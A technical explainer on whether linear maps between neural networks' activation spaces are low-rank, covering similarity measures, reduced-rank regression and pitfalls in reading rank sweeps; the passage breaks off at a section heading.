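# Low-rank structure in maps between neural networks' activation spaces

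## What it means for two networks to share a low-dimensional subspace

Two neural networks share a low-dimensional subspace when a small number of directions in one network's internal activity are enough to predict whatever is predictable in the other's. A linear map, which computes each output number as a weighted sum of input numbers, can often predict one network's internal activity from another's with fair accuracy, even when the networks differ in size and come from different developers. Whether the map needs thousands of directions to do this or only a few dozen is a separate question, and it is harder to answer than it looks because several quite different facts about the networks can produce the same small number.

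### Activations and the maps between them

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and the number of units is the layer's width. Each unit outputs one number, called its activation, so a layer of width 2,304 turns an input into a list of 2,304 numbers. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. In a language model, the list usually describes the model's state at one token, which is a word or piece of a word.

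To compare two networks, a researcher feeds the same inputs to both and records the activations of one layer in each. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) writes these activations as two matrices, X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every unit. If the inputs are sentences, row 17 of each matrix holds that network's activations for sentence 17. Columns with the same number in X and Y do not correspond in this way.

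A cross-model map predicts the rows of Y from the rows of X. The network behind X is the source, and the one behind Y is the target. The two networks can have different widths. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, two Google language models with widths of 2,304 and 3,584. For the base models, they used activations from ten million tokens of text. Each map between these two models has a matrix of about 8.3 million weights and a constant offset for each target coordinate, so it is strictly an affine map.

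The rank of a linear map is the number of independent directions in its output. Suppose a source has three units, a, b and c, a target has two, and the map predicts a + b for one target unit and 2a + 2b for the other. The map has rank 1, because both outputs depend only on a + b. If it predicted a + b and c instead, its rank would be 2. A map's rank cannot exceed the smaller of the two widths, so the limit for the Gemma pair is 2,304. In the rank 1 example, changing c, or raising a and lowering b by the same amount, does not affect the prediction, so these are private dimensions of the source. Neuroscientists use similar vocabulary for groups of neurons. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* models target activity as a low-rank linear function of source activity plus a remainder, and treats the patterns outside that function as private to each population.

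A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. If the third unit of a three-unit network always equals the sum of the other two, the network's activations lie in a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of a three-dimensional space. Real activations seldom lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, and principal components describe how close they come. The first principal component is the direction along which the points have the largest variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and each later one is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. For two units that nearly always rise and fall together, the first component runs along the diagonal and might account for 95% of the variance, leaving 5% for the second. The list of variances along all the components is the variance spectrum.

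The usual score for a map is R squared, the share of the target's variance that the map predicts. Suppose the target has two independent coordinates with variances 9 and 1. A map that predicts the large one perfectly and the small one not at all has an R squared of 0.9, and a map that does the reverse has 0.1. Researchers compute the score on inputs held out from the fit, because a map with millions of weights can reproduce its training data without generalizing to new inputs. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fits maps of up to 2,048 × 2,048 weights to only 128 training inputs. It tests them by retrieval among 32 held-out inputs. The mapped vector landed nearest to the right one 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the pair of models, against 3.1% by chance. This is good evidence of a common linear structure but not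 of its rank, since the standard (minimum-norm) least-squares fit to 128 inputs has rank 128 at most, whatever the networks have in common.

### Why a similarity score does not count directions

Much of the literature compares networks with a single number, without fitting a map between them. One of the two dominant measures, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower network has dimensions. Researchers usually average the resulting correlations. CCA does not weight directions by variance, so a low-variance direction counts as much as a high-variance one.

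Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the inputs. For each network one computes the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the mean, and CKA measures how closely the two resulting tables agree on a scale from 0 to 1. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the numerator as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each network. Each pair contributes its squared correlation multiplied by the two variances, so the high-variance components dominate.

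Two pairs of networks can have nearly the same CKA but share very different numbers of directions. If two networks each have two components, with variances 10 and 1, and the large components match perfectly while the small ones don't match at all, their CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. Two networks with a hundred components of equal variance, 99 of which match, have a CKA of 99/100, also 0.99. Averaged CCA separates these cases (0.5 and 0.99), but it is ambiguous too. A mean of 0.5 can come from one perfect correlation out of two or fifty out of a hundred, with the rest zero, or from a hundred correlations of 0.5 each.

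The problem also occurs outside toy cases. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, smallest first, until the CKA difference from the original layer exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT with different random starting weights. By then they had deleted 97% of the components, and the accuracy of a linear sentiment classifier using that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted random noise until its CKA with recordings from monkey brains was close to 1. In one dataset, the adjusted noise still carried less information than the recordings about whether the animal's task concerned color or motion.

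CCA's errors are mostly false positives. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out that if the two networks' combined width exceeds the number of inputs, CCA automatically finds correlations of exactly 1. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) warns that leftover noisy dimensions can also produce high correlations. Comparing CKA scores can mislead too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a higher CKA between language models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Random networks have learned nothing, so a high score alone cannot measure shared learning or the number of dimensions it occupies.

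### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) prompted much of the recent work. It proposes that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the real objects. On this view, images and sentences are like the shadows, and a sufficiently capable network recovers the structure of the reality that produces them.

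Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more benchmark tasks also resembled one another more. Better language models also aligned more closely with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. To measure alignment, they listed the few inputs closest to each input in each network and calculated how much the two networks' lists overlapped. The language–vision score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement between the networks.

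Their definition of alignment compares only the networks' kernels, the tables of dot products between representations of inputs, and doesn't specify a dimension. Two networks can agree perfectly on a table of rank 5 or rank 5,000, so a finding that networks converge is compatible with a very small shared subspace or a very large one. This is true whether the convergence is global or, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, confined to local neighborhoods.

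Some theories of why networks converge suggest a large shared subspace. Bello and colleagues assume a universal feature space with more dimensions than either network has, and that each network holds a projection of it. A linear map between the networks can then exist without a small shared subspace. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, treat what the networks converge to as an open question. They propose that the common signal is a sparse table of objects and attributes, in which each object has a few of many possible attributes and each network encodes an attribute as a direction. A sparse signal need not be low-dimensional. In one of their analyses, an input could use 128 of 16,384 attributes. Any single input needs few directions under this model, but the inputs taken together may need every direction the network has.

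Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that alignment between two networks does not establish what their internal states represent, because a state can covary with many things at once. Counting shared dimensions does not establish this either. Below, "shared content" means only information about the input that is present in both networks.

### Three claims about dimension

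Three claims are easy to run together under the phrase "shared low-dimensional subspace":

- Compact activations: a few principal components hold nearly all the variance of each network's activations.
- A low-rank map: the best linear map from one network to the other has low rank, or loses little accuracy under a tight limit on rank. (Reduced-rank regression is the standard way to fit a map under such a limit.)
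- Small shared content: the information present in both networks takes up only a few dimensions.

Two networks can share more dimensions than the few that hold most of their variance. Suppose the inputs are pictures of a ball that vary independently in brightness, size and position, and two three-unit networks both encode all three properties, brightness with variance 98 and the other two with variance 1 each. One component holds 98% of the variance in each network, but the networks share all three properties, so the best map between them has rank 3. A rank-1 map would still reach an R squared of 0.98, and a researcher satisfied with that would report one shared dimension. Rescaling the target network's units so that each property has variance 1 would leave the shared content unchanged but lower the best rank-1 map's R squared to 0.33.

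A map can also have low rank because the target is small. If the source has a thousand units and the target has two, the map cannot exceed rank 2, whatever the source. A map into a wide target can also have low rank if all the target's units vary with only a few quantities. Kornblith and colleagues examined, component by component, image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. In the layer just before the output, which has 64 units, they found that the shared subspace had about ten dimensions. The image collection, CIFAR-10, has ten classes, which suggests that the task determined the number of shared dimensions. A classifier for a hundred classes might well have given a larger number.

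The directions that predict the target also don't have to be the source's main ones. In *Inter-Area Communication in the Brain* (2018), a thesis on two visual areas of the cortex, V1 and V2, fluctuations in V2 depended on a small subset of V1's activity patterns, which were distinct from the largest fluctuations within V1. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) also distinguishes predictive directions from principal components, and describes alignment as the intersection of two spaces. This description is helpful but loose, because two activation spaces have no coordinates in common. They intersect only through some map, and the size of the intersection depends on the kind of map allowed. For example, if one network stores a quantity x, distributed symmetrically around zero, and another stores x², the first fully determines the second, but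 the best linear map between them predicts nothing.

### What depends on the answer

Probes, steering vectors and feature labels take work to make for each new model, and a low-rank map would let people reuse them across models with relatively few weights. A probe is a direction in activation space used to detect whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's output. A feature label is a human description of a direction. At rank 50, the map between the two Gemma models needs about 294,000 weights instead of 8.3 million.

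Transfer through unrestricted linear maps works to a useful degree. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) transferred directions among three language models from different families. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did of their performance in 11 of 12 model pairs, though nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

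Successfully mapping one direction between two networks is weak evidence that the rest of the space maps well. *VERS* (2026) mapped a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion, and the direction shortened their output at every size. Mapping whole states worked less well. *VERS* used two components from the small model, one that explains a state in words and one that rebuilds the state from the explanation. Together they recovered between 33% and 39% of the variance in two larger models, compared with 63% in the small model.

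In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used a rotation fitted on 6,000 words to transfer steering vectors for other words between language models. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unconstrained linear map. A rotation preserves lengths and angles throughout the subspace it matches, so it does not compress activity into a few directions. Its success is therefore not evidence of a small interface between the models.

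A small shared subspace would also limit what can be transferred. A steering vector that lies entirely in dimensions the source model doesn't share maps to zero. Bello and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 feature directions for one layer of Gemma-2 2B. A rank-50 map could keep at most 50 of them linearly independent, so many features with different labels would become linear combinations of one another in the larger model.

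## How a map of limited rank is fitted

Reduced-rank regression finds the rank-50 matrix that predicts one Gemma model's activations from the other's with the smallest squared error. *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression* (Greenberg and Avron, 2025) credits the method to the statistician Anderson and its name to Izenman. Neuroscientists now use it widely to relate the activity of two brain areas. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) is a tutorial for them, and the same mathematics applies to artificial networks.

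### The three steps

As before, X holds the source's activations and Y the target's, with one row per input. Every column should have a mean of zero. Otherwise the average activations usually take up a separate direction, which raises the map's rank by one.

1. Fit the unrestricted map by least squares: W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. It has a row for every source unit and a column for every target unit. (With fewer inputs than source units, XᵀX has no inverse, and a pseudo-inverse takes its place.)
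2. Compute the predictions XW and their singular value decomposition, XW = USVᵀ.
3. Keep the first r columns of V, written V_r, and project W onto them: W_r = W V_r V_rᵀ.

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. In step 2, each piece has a direction in the target's activation space (a right singular vector, which is a column of V), a score for every input along that direction (a column of U), and a size (a singular value, on the diagonal of S). The right singular vectors are the principal components of the predicted activity. Multiplying a prediction by V_r V_rᵀ removes the part outside the span of the first r components.

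The resulting map has a bottleneck. For the Gemma pair at rank 50, the matrix W V_r turns 2,304 source activations into 50 numbers, and V_rᵀ expands them into 3,584 predictions.

### Why the error has a fixed part

For any map M at all, of any rank,

‖Y − XM‖² = ‖Y − XW‖² + ‖XW − XM‖².

The least-squares residual, Y − XW, is at right angles to every column of X, because otherwise a different W would fit better. Each column of XW − XM is a combination of the columns of X, so it is also at right angles to the residual. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of Y − XM is therefore the sum of the squared lengths of Y − XW and XW − XM.

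The term ‖Y − XW‖² measures the target activity that no linear map from this source can predict, and it does not depend on M. Fitting a low-rank map therefore means making XM as close as possible to XW. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that the closest rank-r matrix is the sum of the r largest terms in the singular value decomposition of XW. That matrix is XW V_r V_rᵀ, which W_r produces exactly.

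The error on the fitting data at rank r is then the fixed part plus the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values. One decomposition gives the best map at every rank. This formula does not hold for held-out inputs, where increasing the rank can make predictions worse. If two singular values are equal and the rank limit falls between them, several maps are equally good.

As the split shows, the method requires only the predictable part of the target's activity to be low-dimensional. A map of rank 5 can therefore capture everything a source linearly predicts about a target whose activity fills thousands of dimensions. Greenberg and Avron describe the method as implicitly assuming that the target's activity itself lies in a low-dimensional subspace, which is stricter than necessary.

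### Computing the map at scale

Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026) prove in *On Reduced Rank Regression* that three formulas for the solution give the same matrix. The formulas differ in speed and rounding error. When there are more inputs than source units, the three-step version is the fastest. It needs only the products XᵀX and XᵀY, which a program can add up batch by batch. For ten million tokens of Gemma-2 2B activations, X has 23 billion entries, but XᵀX has 5.3 million and XᵀY has 8.3 million. When there are fewer inputs than source units, decomposing X directly is faster.

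Rounding error matters most at high ranks. In one test, the source had 1,000 units, but its activations spanned at most 500 dimensions. The fit used a million inputs and 32-bit arithmetic on a graphics processor. At a rank limit of 900, the three-step version had a mean squared error of about 0.05, while the other two had errors of about 6 and 33. At a rank limit of 100, all three had the same error. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven recommend 64-bit arithmetic when the source's activations may not span their whole space. Trained networks' activations are often close to this case, so an imprecise fit could distort the high-rank results when ranks are compared.

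### Adding a ridge penalty

Least squares overfits when there are few inputs relative to the number of units. Ridge regression counters this by adding λ‖W‖² to the error, which penalizes large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and researchers usually choose it by testing on held-out data.

The penalty can be combined with a rank limit by adding rows to X and Y. X gains one row for each source unit, with √λ in that unit's column and zeros elsewhere, and Y gains the same number of rows of zeros. The squared error on the added rows is λ‖W‖², so the penalized problem becomes an ordinary reduced-rank regression on the longer matrices. Without the rank limit, the solution is W_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. V_r comes from the singular value decomposition of the longer X times W_λ, and the rank-limited solution is W_λ V_r V_rᵀ. Greenberg and Avron credit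 this solution to Mukherjee and Zhu, and *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* also uses it.

A simpler version of the method takes V_r from XW_λ alone, without the added rows. The main text of Wu and Pillow's tutorial gives this version, but the derivation in their appendix includes the added rows. The two versions agree when λ is zero. When λ is positive, only the appendix's version minimizes the penalized error, and the simpler version discounts low-variance source directions too heavily. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* uses the simpler version to find r directions, then fits a second ridge regression from those directions to the brain recordings. This refit can change the weights when there is a penalty, but would change nothing without one. Two papers that both report ridge reduced-rank regression may therefore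 have fitted different maps, though the difference is probably small when λ is small compared with the source variances (summed over inputs) that matter.

The penalty can also change the apparent number of shared dimensions. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in V2 from 111 in V1. On held-out data, the unpenalized map performed best at rank 4. The map with a ridge penalty performed better at every rank and kept improving up to rank 7, so the unpenalized fit had missed some predictive directions because of noise.

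### Training the two factors by gradient descent

Another way to limit the rank to r is to write the map as W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The matrices that can be written this way are exactly those of rank r or less. The map is then a network of two linear layers with r units between them, and gradient descent can train A and B to reduce the error. The r middle units mean little individually, because multiplying A on the right by an invertible r × r matrix and B on the left by its inverse can change all of them without changing the map.

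With squared error and two layers, gradient descent almost never gets stuck, even though the error is not a convex function of A and B together. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) shows that every local minimum is a global one in this case. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) shows that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from almost any starting point if the step sizes are suitable. With enough training, AB therefore approaches the same W_r as the three-step method, unless a tie between singular values leaves several answers.

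The two methods give different maps when training departs from these conditions, most importantly when it uses a different loss. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó et al., 2021) distinguishes direct matching, which fits the map to reproduce the target's activations, from task-loss matching, which trains the map so that the combined network performs a task. Task-loss matching has no closed-form solution, and the guarantee for squared error doesn't cover it.

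Weight decay, a common default in training software, is another departure. Penalizing the squared entries of the factors A and B separately is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the singular values of AB, whereas ridge penalizes the sum of their squares. Weight decay therefore tends to remove weak directions altogether, so the finished map can have a lower rank than r. Stopping early has a similar effect, since gradient descent makes slow progress along source directions with low variance. Adding a third linear layer weakens the guarantee, because training then reaches the best map of some rank, but that rank can't be predicted in advance.

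### Four ways to choose the directions

Reduced-rank regression has three common alternatives. A researcher can truncate W, keeping only its r largest singular values and their singular vectors. Principal-component regression keeps the r source directions with the largest variance and predicts the target from those. CCA, described earlier, keeps the r most strongly correlated pairs of directions.

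A small example separates them. Suppose a source has three uncorrelated units with variances 1000, 100 and 1, and a target has two units. Source unit 1 has no effect on the target. Source unit 2 determines target unit 1 with weight 1, and source unit 3 determines target unit 2 with weight 3. There is no noise. The target's variances are then 100 and 9 (the squared weight times the source variance), which makes 109 in total. The map is

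W = [0 0; 1 0; 0 3],

with a row for each source unit, and its rank is 2.

| Method | What it keeps at rank 1 | Target variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-component regression | Source unit 1, which has the largest variance | 0% |
| Truncating W | Source unit 3, which has the largest weight | 8% |
| Reduced-rank regression | Source unit 2, which predicts the most target variance | 92% |
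| CCA | Any mixture of source units 2 and 3, since both correlate perfectly with the target | 8% to 92% |

Principal-component regression would overstate the rank of the map because it chooses the source's main directions without using the target. It explains 92% at rank 2 and reaches 100% only at rank 3. The gap between its results and those of reduced-rank regression shows how far the source's main directions are from the directions that best predict the target.

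Truncating W is the more tempting mistake because it applies the same decomposition to a matrix that is already available. Wu and Pillow explain that the target variance explained by a source direction equals the source variance along it times the square of its weight. Source unit 3 has a larger weight than source unit 2, but it varies so little that it explains only 9 units of target variance, while unit 2 explains 100. The two methods agree if the source varies equally in all directions, but activations rarely vary this way.

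CCA finds two perfect correlations, so it gets the rank right, but the correlations don't show that one of the shared directions carries eleven times as much target variance as the other. Csiszárik and colleagues describe a variant, SVCCA, as a remedy for CCA's sensitivity to small, noisy directions. SVCCA discards each network's smallest principal components before running CCA. With a typical threshold of 99% of the variance, it would discard source unit 3, which holds 0.09% of the source's variance. It would then report one perfect correlation and one of zero, missing a real shared dimension.

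Wu and Pillow propose an index of how well a map lines up with the source's main directions. It runs from 0, when the largest weights fall on the directions with the least variance, to 1, when they fall on those with the most. In the example it is 0. They also suggest using the participation ratio to measure how evenly the predicted variance is spread. This is the square of the sum of the variances, divided by the sum of their squares. For predicted variances of 100 and 9 it is about 1.2, although the rank is 2. As in the earlier example of the ball, the two numbers differ because the participation ratio weights the shared directions by variance, while the rank only counts them.

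### Private dimensions

In the example, source unit 1 is private, even though it accounts for 91% of the source's variance. The idea comes from neuroscience. *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019) gave the name "communication subspace" to the few V1 patterns that relate to fluctuations in V2. The relation between two groups of neurons within V1 was less selective, which suggests that the small number of patterns reflected the link between the areas and was not simply a property of V1.

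The prediction depends on the source only through the r columns of W V_r. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics* calls these columns the predictive dimensions. The private dimensions are the directions at right angles to all of them, so a source with p units has p − r private dimensions.

Some of these dimensions may be private only because of the rank limit. At rank 1, reduced-rank regression treats source unit 3 as private, although it determines target unit 2 completely. A rank-50 map from Gemma-2 2B has 2,254 private dimensions whatever the two models share. The count is informative about the networks only if a higher rank would not predict the target better, so every difficulty in choosing the rank also affects the count. Some other methods estimate private activity directly. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics*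 (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes models that explain each brain area's activity as a mixture of hidden variables, some shared between areas and some private to one.

Wu and Pillow consider the name "communication subspace" misleading because a regression finds correlations and cannot show that a signal passed from one area to the other. Both areas could be responding to a third area. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* avoids the name for a similar reason and uses "additive interaction subspaces" instead. No signal passes between two separately trained networks, and their activations correlate because both are processing the same inputs.

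### Why a rotation has full rank

Csiszárik and colleagues compare unrestricted linear maps, maps of limited rank, and orthogonal maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space. Finding the best orthogonal map is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. For two networks of equal width, the solution is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

The formula drops S, which holds the strengths of the relationships between source and target directions, so Q gives every direction a weight of 1, whether the relationship is strong, weak or absent. An orthogonal map never shrinks a direction to zero, so its rank equals the full width of the space, even if the two networks have only one direction in common.

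The example shows how much this can worsen the fit. If we add a third target unit that always outputs zero, both networks have three units. The best orthogonal map correctly sends source unit 2 to target unit 1 and source unit 3 to target unit 2, but it must then send source unit 1 to target unit 3, where it predicts a variance of 1000 instead of zero. R squared is about −8, far worse than predicting zero everywhere. Allowing one overall scale factor, as some versions do, raises it to about 9%. An unrestricted map predicts the same target perfectly at rank 2.

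A Procrustes fit can therefore be poor because the source has large private dimensions, even when the networks share substantial structure. A good fit requires the two networks to have similar variance spectra as well as matching directions.

### Source, target and scale

Reduced-rank regression is not symmetric. Suppose the two-unit network in the example (without the silent unit) becomes the source, and the three-unit network becomes the target. The total variance to predict is now 1101, of which 1000 is unpredictable. The best unrestricted map explains 9.2% of the variance, and the best rank-1 map explains 9.1%. The rank-1 map therefore reaches 99% of the achievable performance, compared with 92% in the original direction. A researcher who chose the smallest rank that reaches 99% of the maximum would report rank 2 for the original direction and rank 1 for the reverse, although the unrestricted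 maps have rank 2 both ways.

The scale of the target matters just as much. If target unit 2's activations were ten times as large, its variance would be 900 instead of 9. The best rank-1 map would then use source unit 3, discard source unit 2 and explain 90% of the variance. The best rank-1 map in the reverse direction, from target to source, would still use target unit 1 to predict source unit 2, so the two maps would use entirely different directions. When a few target units vary far more than the rest, a low-rank map mostly predicts those few.

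Researchers often deal with this by rescaling every target unit to a variance of 1, which in the example makes the two shared directions tie at 50% each. A stronger correction, called whitening, also removes the correlations between target units. Wu and Pillow show that reduced-rank regression on a whitened target gives the same directions as CCA. They also derive a version of the regression that gives less weight to errors in the noisier target directions. In the recordings from V1 and V2, this version improved on the standard method at every rank above 3, but by less than a ridge penalty did. Most artificial networks give the same activations for the same input every time, so they have little noise in this sense. The leftover error is target activity that the source does not linearly predict, and giving it less weight brings the result closer to CCA.

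Rescaling the source changes the predictions of a map fitted with a ridge penalty. For example, multiplying source unit 3 by 10 reduces the weight required for the same predictions from 3 to 0.3, which reduces the penalty on that weight a hundredfold. Without a penalty, the weights adjust to compensate for the rescaling and the predictions stay the same.

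## What a rank sweep measures

A rank sweep fits the same map at a series of rank limits and plots performance against the limit. The curve usually climbs steeply and then levels off. Researchers often summarize it by the saturation rank, the smallest rank at which performance reaches a chosen share, such as 99%, of its maximum. The curve depends partly on how the target's variance is spread over its principal components, so a saturation rank of 30 doesn't establish that two networks share about 30 dimensions. Two networks that share every dimension can still produce a curve that levels off early if a few components hold most of the target's variance.

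### Two networks that share everything

Suppose two networks each have 2,048 units, and the target's activations are an exact rotation of the source's. Both networks then hold the same information, in 2,048 dimensions. The best unrestricted map is that rotation, with an R squared of 1.

The predictions of this map equal the target's activations, so their singular value decomposition gives the target's own principal components. The best rank-r map keeps the first r of these. If v_k is the target's variance along component k, then

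R²(r) = (v₁ + … + v_r) / (v₁ + … + v₂₀₄₈).

The curve is the running total of the target's variance spectrum and contains no other information. Its shape depends entirely on how fast the variances fall:

| Variance of component k | R² at rank 4 | R² at rank 32 | R² at rank 256 | Rank for 90% | Rank for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all k | 0.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 1,844 | 2,028 |
| Proportional to 1/k | 25% | 49% | 75% | 902 | 1,887 |
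| Proportional to 1/k² | 87% | 98% | 99.8% | 6 | 59 |

The networks share all 2,048 dimensions in every row, but a researcher who saw only the last row would probably report a shared subspace of a few dozen dimensions. In the 1/k row, each doubling of the rank adds about 8.5 percentage points, so the curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic rank axis. On a linear axis, the same curve misleadingly seems to bend sharply, because the first eighth of the ranks accounts for three quarters of the variance.

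The running total also limits what any other source can achieve. By Eckart and Young's theorem, no matrix of rank r is closer to the target's activations than the reconstruction from their first r principal components. On the fitting data, R squared at rank r therefore cannot exceed the share of variance in those components. When the spectrum is steep, this limit is high even at a low rank, whatever the source.

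A worse source does not necessarily change the saturation rank either. If a source predicts exactly 10% of the variance along each target component, the curve is a tenth as high as for the rotation but has the same shape. With the 1/k² spectrum, it still reaches 99% of its maximum at rank 59.

### The saturation rank depends on the threshold

For the 1/k² spectrum, the saturation rank is 6 at a threshold of 90%, 59 at 99% and 469 at 99.9%. None of these is more correct than the others as the number of dimensions, because the predicted variance falls smoothly and never drops to zero. The saturation rank gives a definite number of dimensions only when the predicted variance ends abruptly, and in that case most reasonable thresholds give similar ranks. Reporting the rank at several thresholds is an easy way to check whether it does.

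The saturation rank also depends on the choice of score. The correlation between a least-squares map's predictions and the target, taken over all units together, is the square root of R squared. Requiring 99% of the maximum correlation therefore means requiring only about 98% of the maximum R squared, which lowers the saturation rank in the same example from 59 to 30.

Some papers use other rules to choose the saturation rank. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* tracks several percentiles of performance across recording sites and requires each to reach 99% of its own maximum. Semedo and colleagues took the smallest rank whose performance was within one standard error of the best. Wu and Pillow point out that this rank varies less between splits of the data than the rank where performance peaks. It still depends on the amount of data, because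 a larger sample has a smaller standard error and the rule then includes weaker directions. Saturation ranks from papers with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

### Too few inputs

A map fitted to n inputs has rank at most n − 1 once the activations are centered, so a small sample alone can create a plateau. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) found such a plateau and at first misinterpreted it.

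They compared five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Four were transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, was a state-space model, which has no attention mechanism and compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. The inputs were 200 short texts, 20 in each of ten categories, and the main analyses used the 160 texts that were neither code nor in a foreign language. They averaged each text's activations over all tokens at each layer.

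Besides fitting maps between pairs of models, they built one space for all five. They reduced each model's activations to its first D principal components, then rotated the five sets of points toward their common average, a method called generalized Procrustes analysis. With D = 100, a held-out text from one model landed nearest to the same text from another 91% of the time at the final layer. A second set of 200 new texts gave 93%. (Chance was 3%, because each test had 32 candidates.)

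Accuracy rose with D and was flat from D = 200 upward. Each fit used only 128 texts, which span at most 127 dimensions after centering. Every component beyond the 127th had zero variance, so accuracy could not change after that point, however many dimensions the models shared. Gabriel and colleagues initially took the plateau for a property of the models, but in the published paper they withdraw that interpretation and conclude that the number of dimensions carrying the common structure is unknown.

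Repeating the sweep with half the inputs exposes this problem. If the plateau moves, it depends on the sample size and is not a property of the networks. For language models, the number of tokens can overstate the sample size, because tokens from the same passage have related activations. Ten thousand tokens from twenty passages may span far fewer useful directions than ten thousand from separate passages.

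### Inputs and targets that use few directions

Even a large sample of inputs reveals only the directions in which those inputs change the activations. The shared space that Gabriel and colleagues first fitted to ordinary prose gave 90% accuracy among ten candidates for commands and bare lists, but only 30% for mathematical expressions and 24% for text dense with symbols, where chance was 10%. When they added code and foreign-language texts to the fit, held-out accuracy on those two categories rose from 45% to 84%, while accuracy on the original eight fell from 92% to 90%. The models already had usable common structure for code and foreign languages, but prose did not provide the data to fit it.

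Wu and Pillow make a similar point about the brain. Semedo and colleagues fitted a separate map for each visual stimulus, so communication could be low-dimensional for every stimulus but high-dimensional across all of them. For example, if ten kinds of input each used a different set of five shared directions, the map for each kind would have rank 5, but a single map for all the inputs would have rank 50.

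The target can impose its own limit. Suppose a researcher scores the mapped activations with a fixed linear classifier for ten classes. Only the nine differences between class scores affect its decisions, so a map that kept just those nine directions would leave every decision unchanged. The best possible accuracy is then available at rank 9, even if the networks share a thousand dimensions. (Reduced-rank regression might need a higher rank to find all nine, since it picks directions by variance and not by their effect on the classifier.)

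### Noise and ridge penalties

When the target is noisy, as brain recordings are, held-out performance typically rises to a peak and then declines as rank increases. Each added direction has many weights to estimate. A rank-1 map from 111 neurons to 37 has 147 free weights, and noise in the data causes an error in each. A direction improves held-out predictions only if the variance it predicts is greater than the error from estimating its weights. More data reduces this error, so weaker directions can improve predictions and the peak moves to a higher rank. The peak is therefore best interpreted as the number of directions that a given amount of data can support.

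In Wu and Pillow's analysis of a V1–V2 recording from Semedo and colleagues' study, a ridge penalty moved the peak to a higher rank. A penalty can also lower the measured rank. In the rotation example with the 1/k spectrum, suppose the penalty λ equals the variance of component 32, summed over the inputs. The ridge map then multiplies component k by 32/(32 + k), which shrinks the first component by 3%, the 32nd by half and the 256th by 89%. Although the networks are unchanged, the unrestricted map's R squared drops from 100% to 61%, and the 99% saturation rank drops from 1,887 to about 770.

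This penalty is far too strong for noiseless data, and testing on held-out inputs would show that. But with real data, researchers usually choose one λ for all directions based on total error, which comes mostly from the large components, so a penalty that suits those can be too strong for the small ones.

### Low ceilings and easy tests

A saturation rank describes only the variance that the best unrestricted map explains. If that map explains 10% of the target's variance, the other 90% could be noise, activity private to the target, or information that both networks hold in forms no linear map can connect, like x and x² in the earlier example. A saturation rank of 5 is therefore a much weaker result with an R squared of 0.1 than with an R squared of 0.9, although a plot that scales every curve to its own maximum makes the two look the same.

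A very easy test also flattens the curve. Finding the right text among 32 requires only enough directions to tell those 32 apart. Once accuracy is near 100%, more shared directions can barely raise it, though they might still help a great deal in a search among a million candidates. For this reason, Gabriel and colleagues caution that their accuracies are not comparable with those for retrieval from large databases.

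### A few directions with most of the variance

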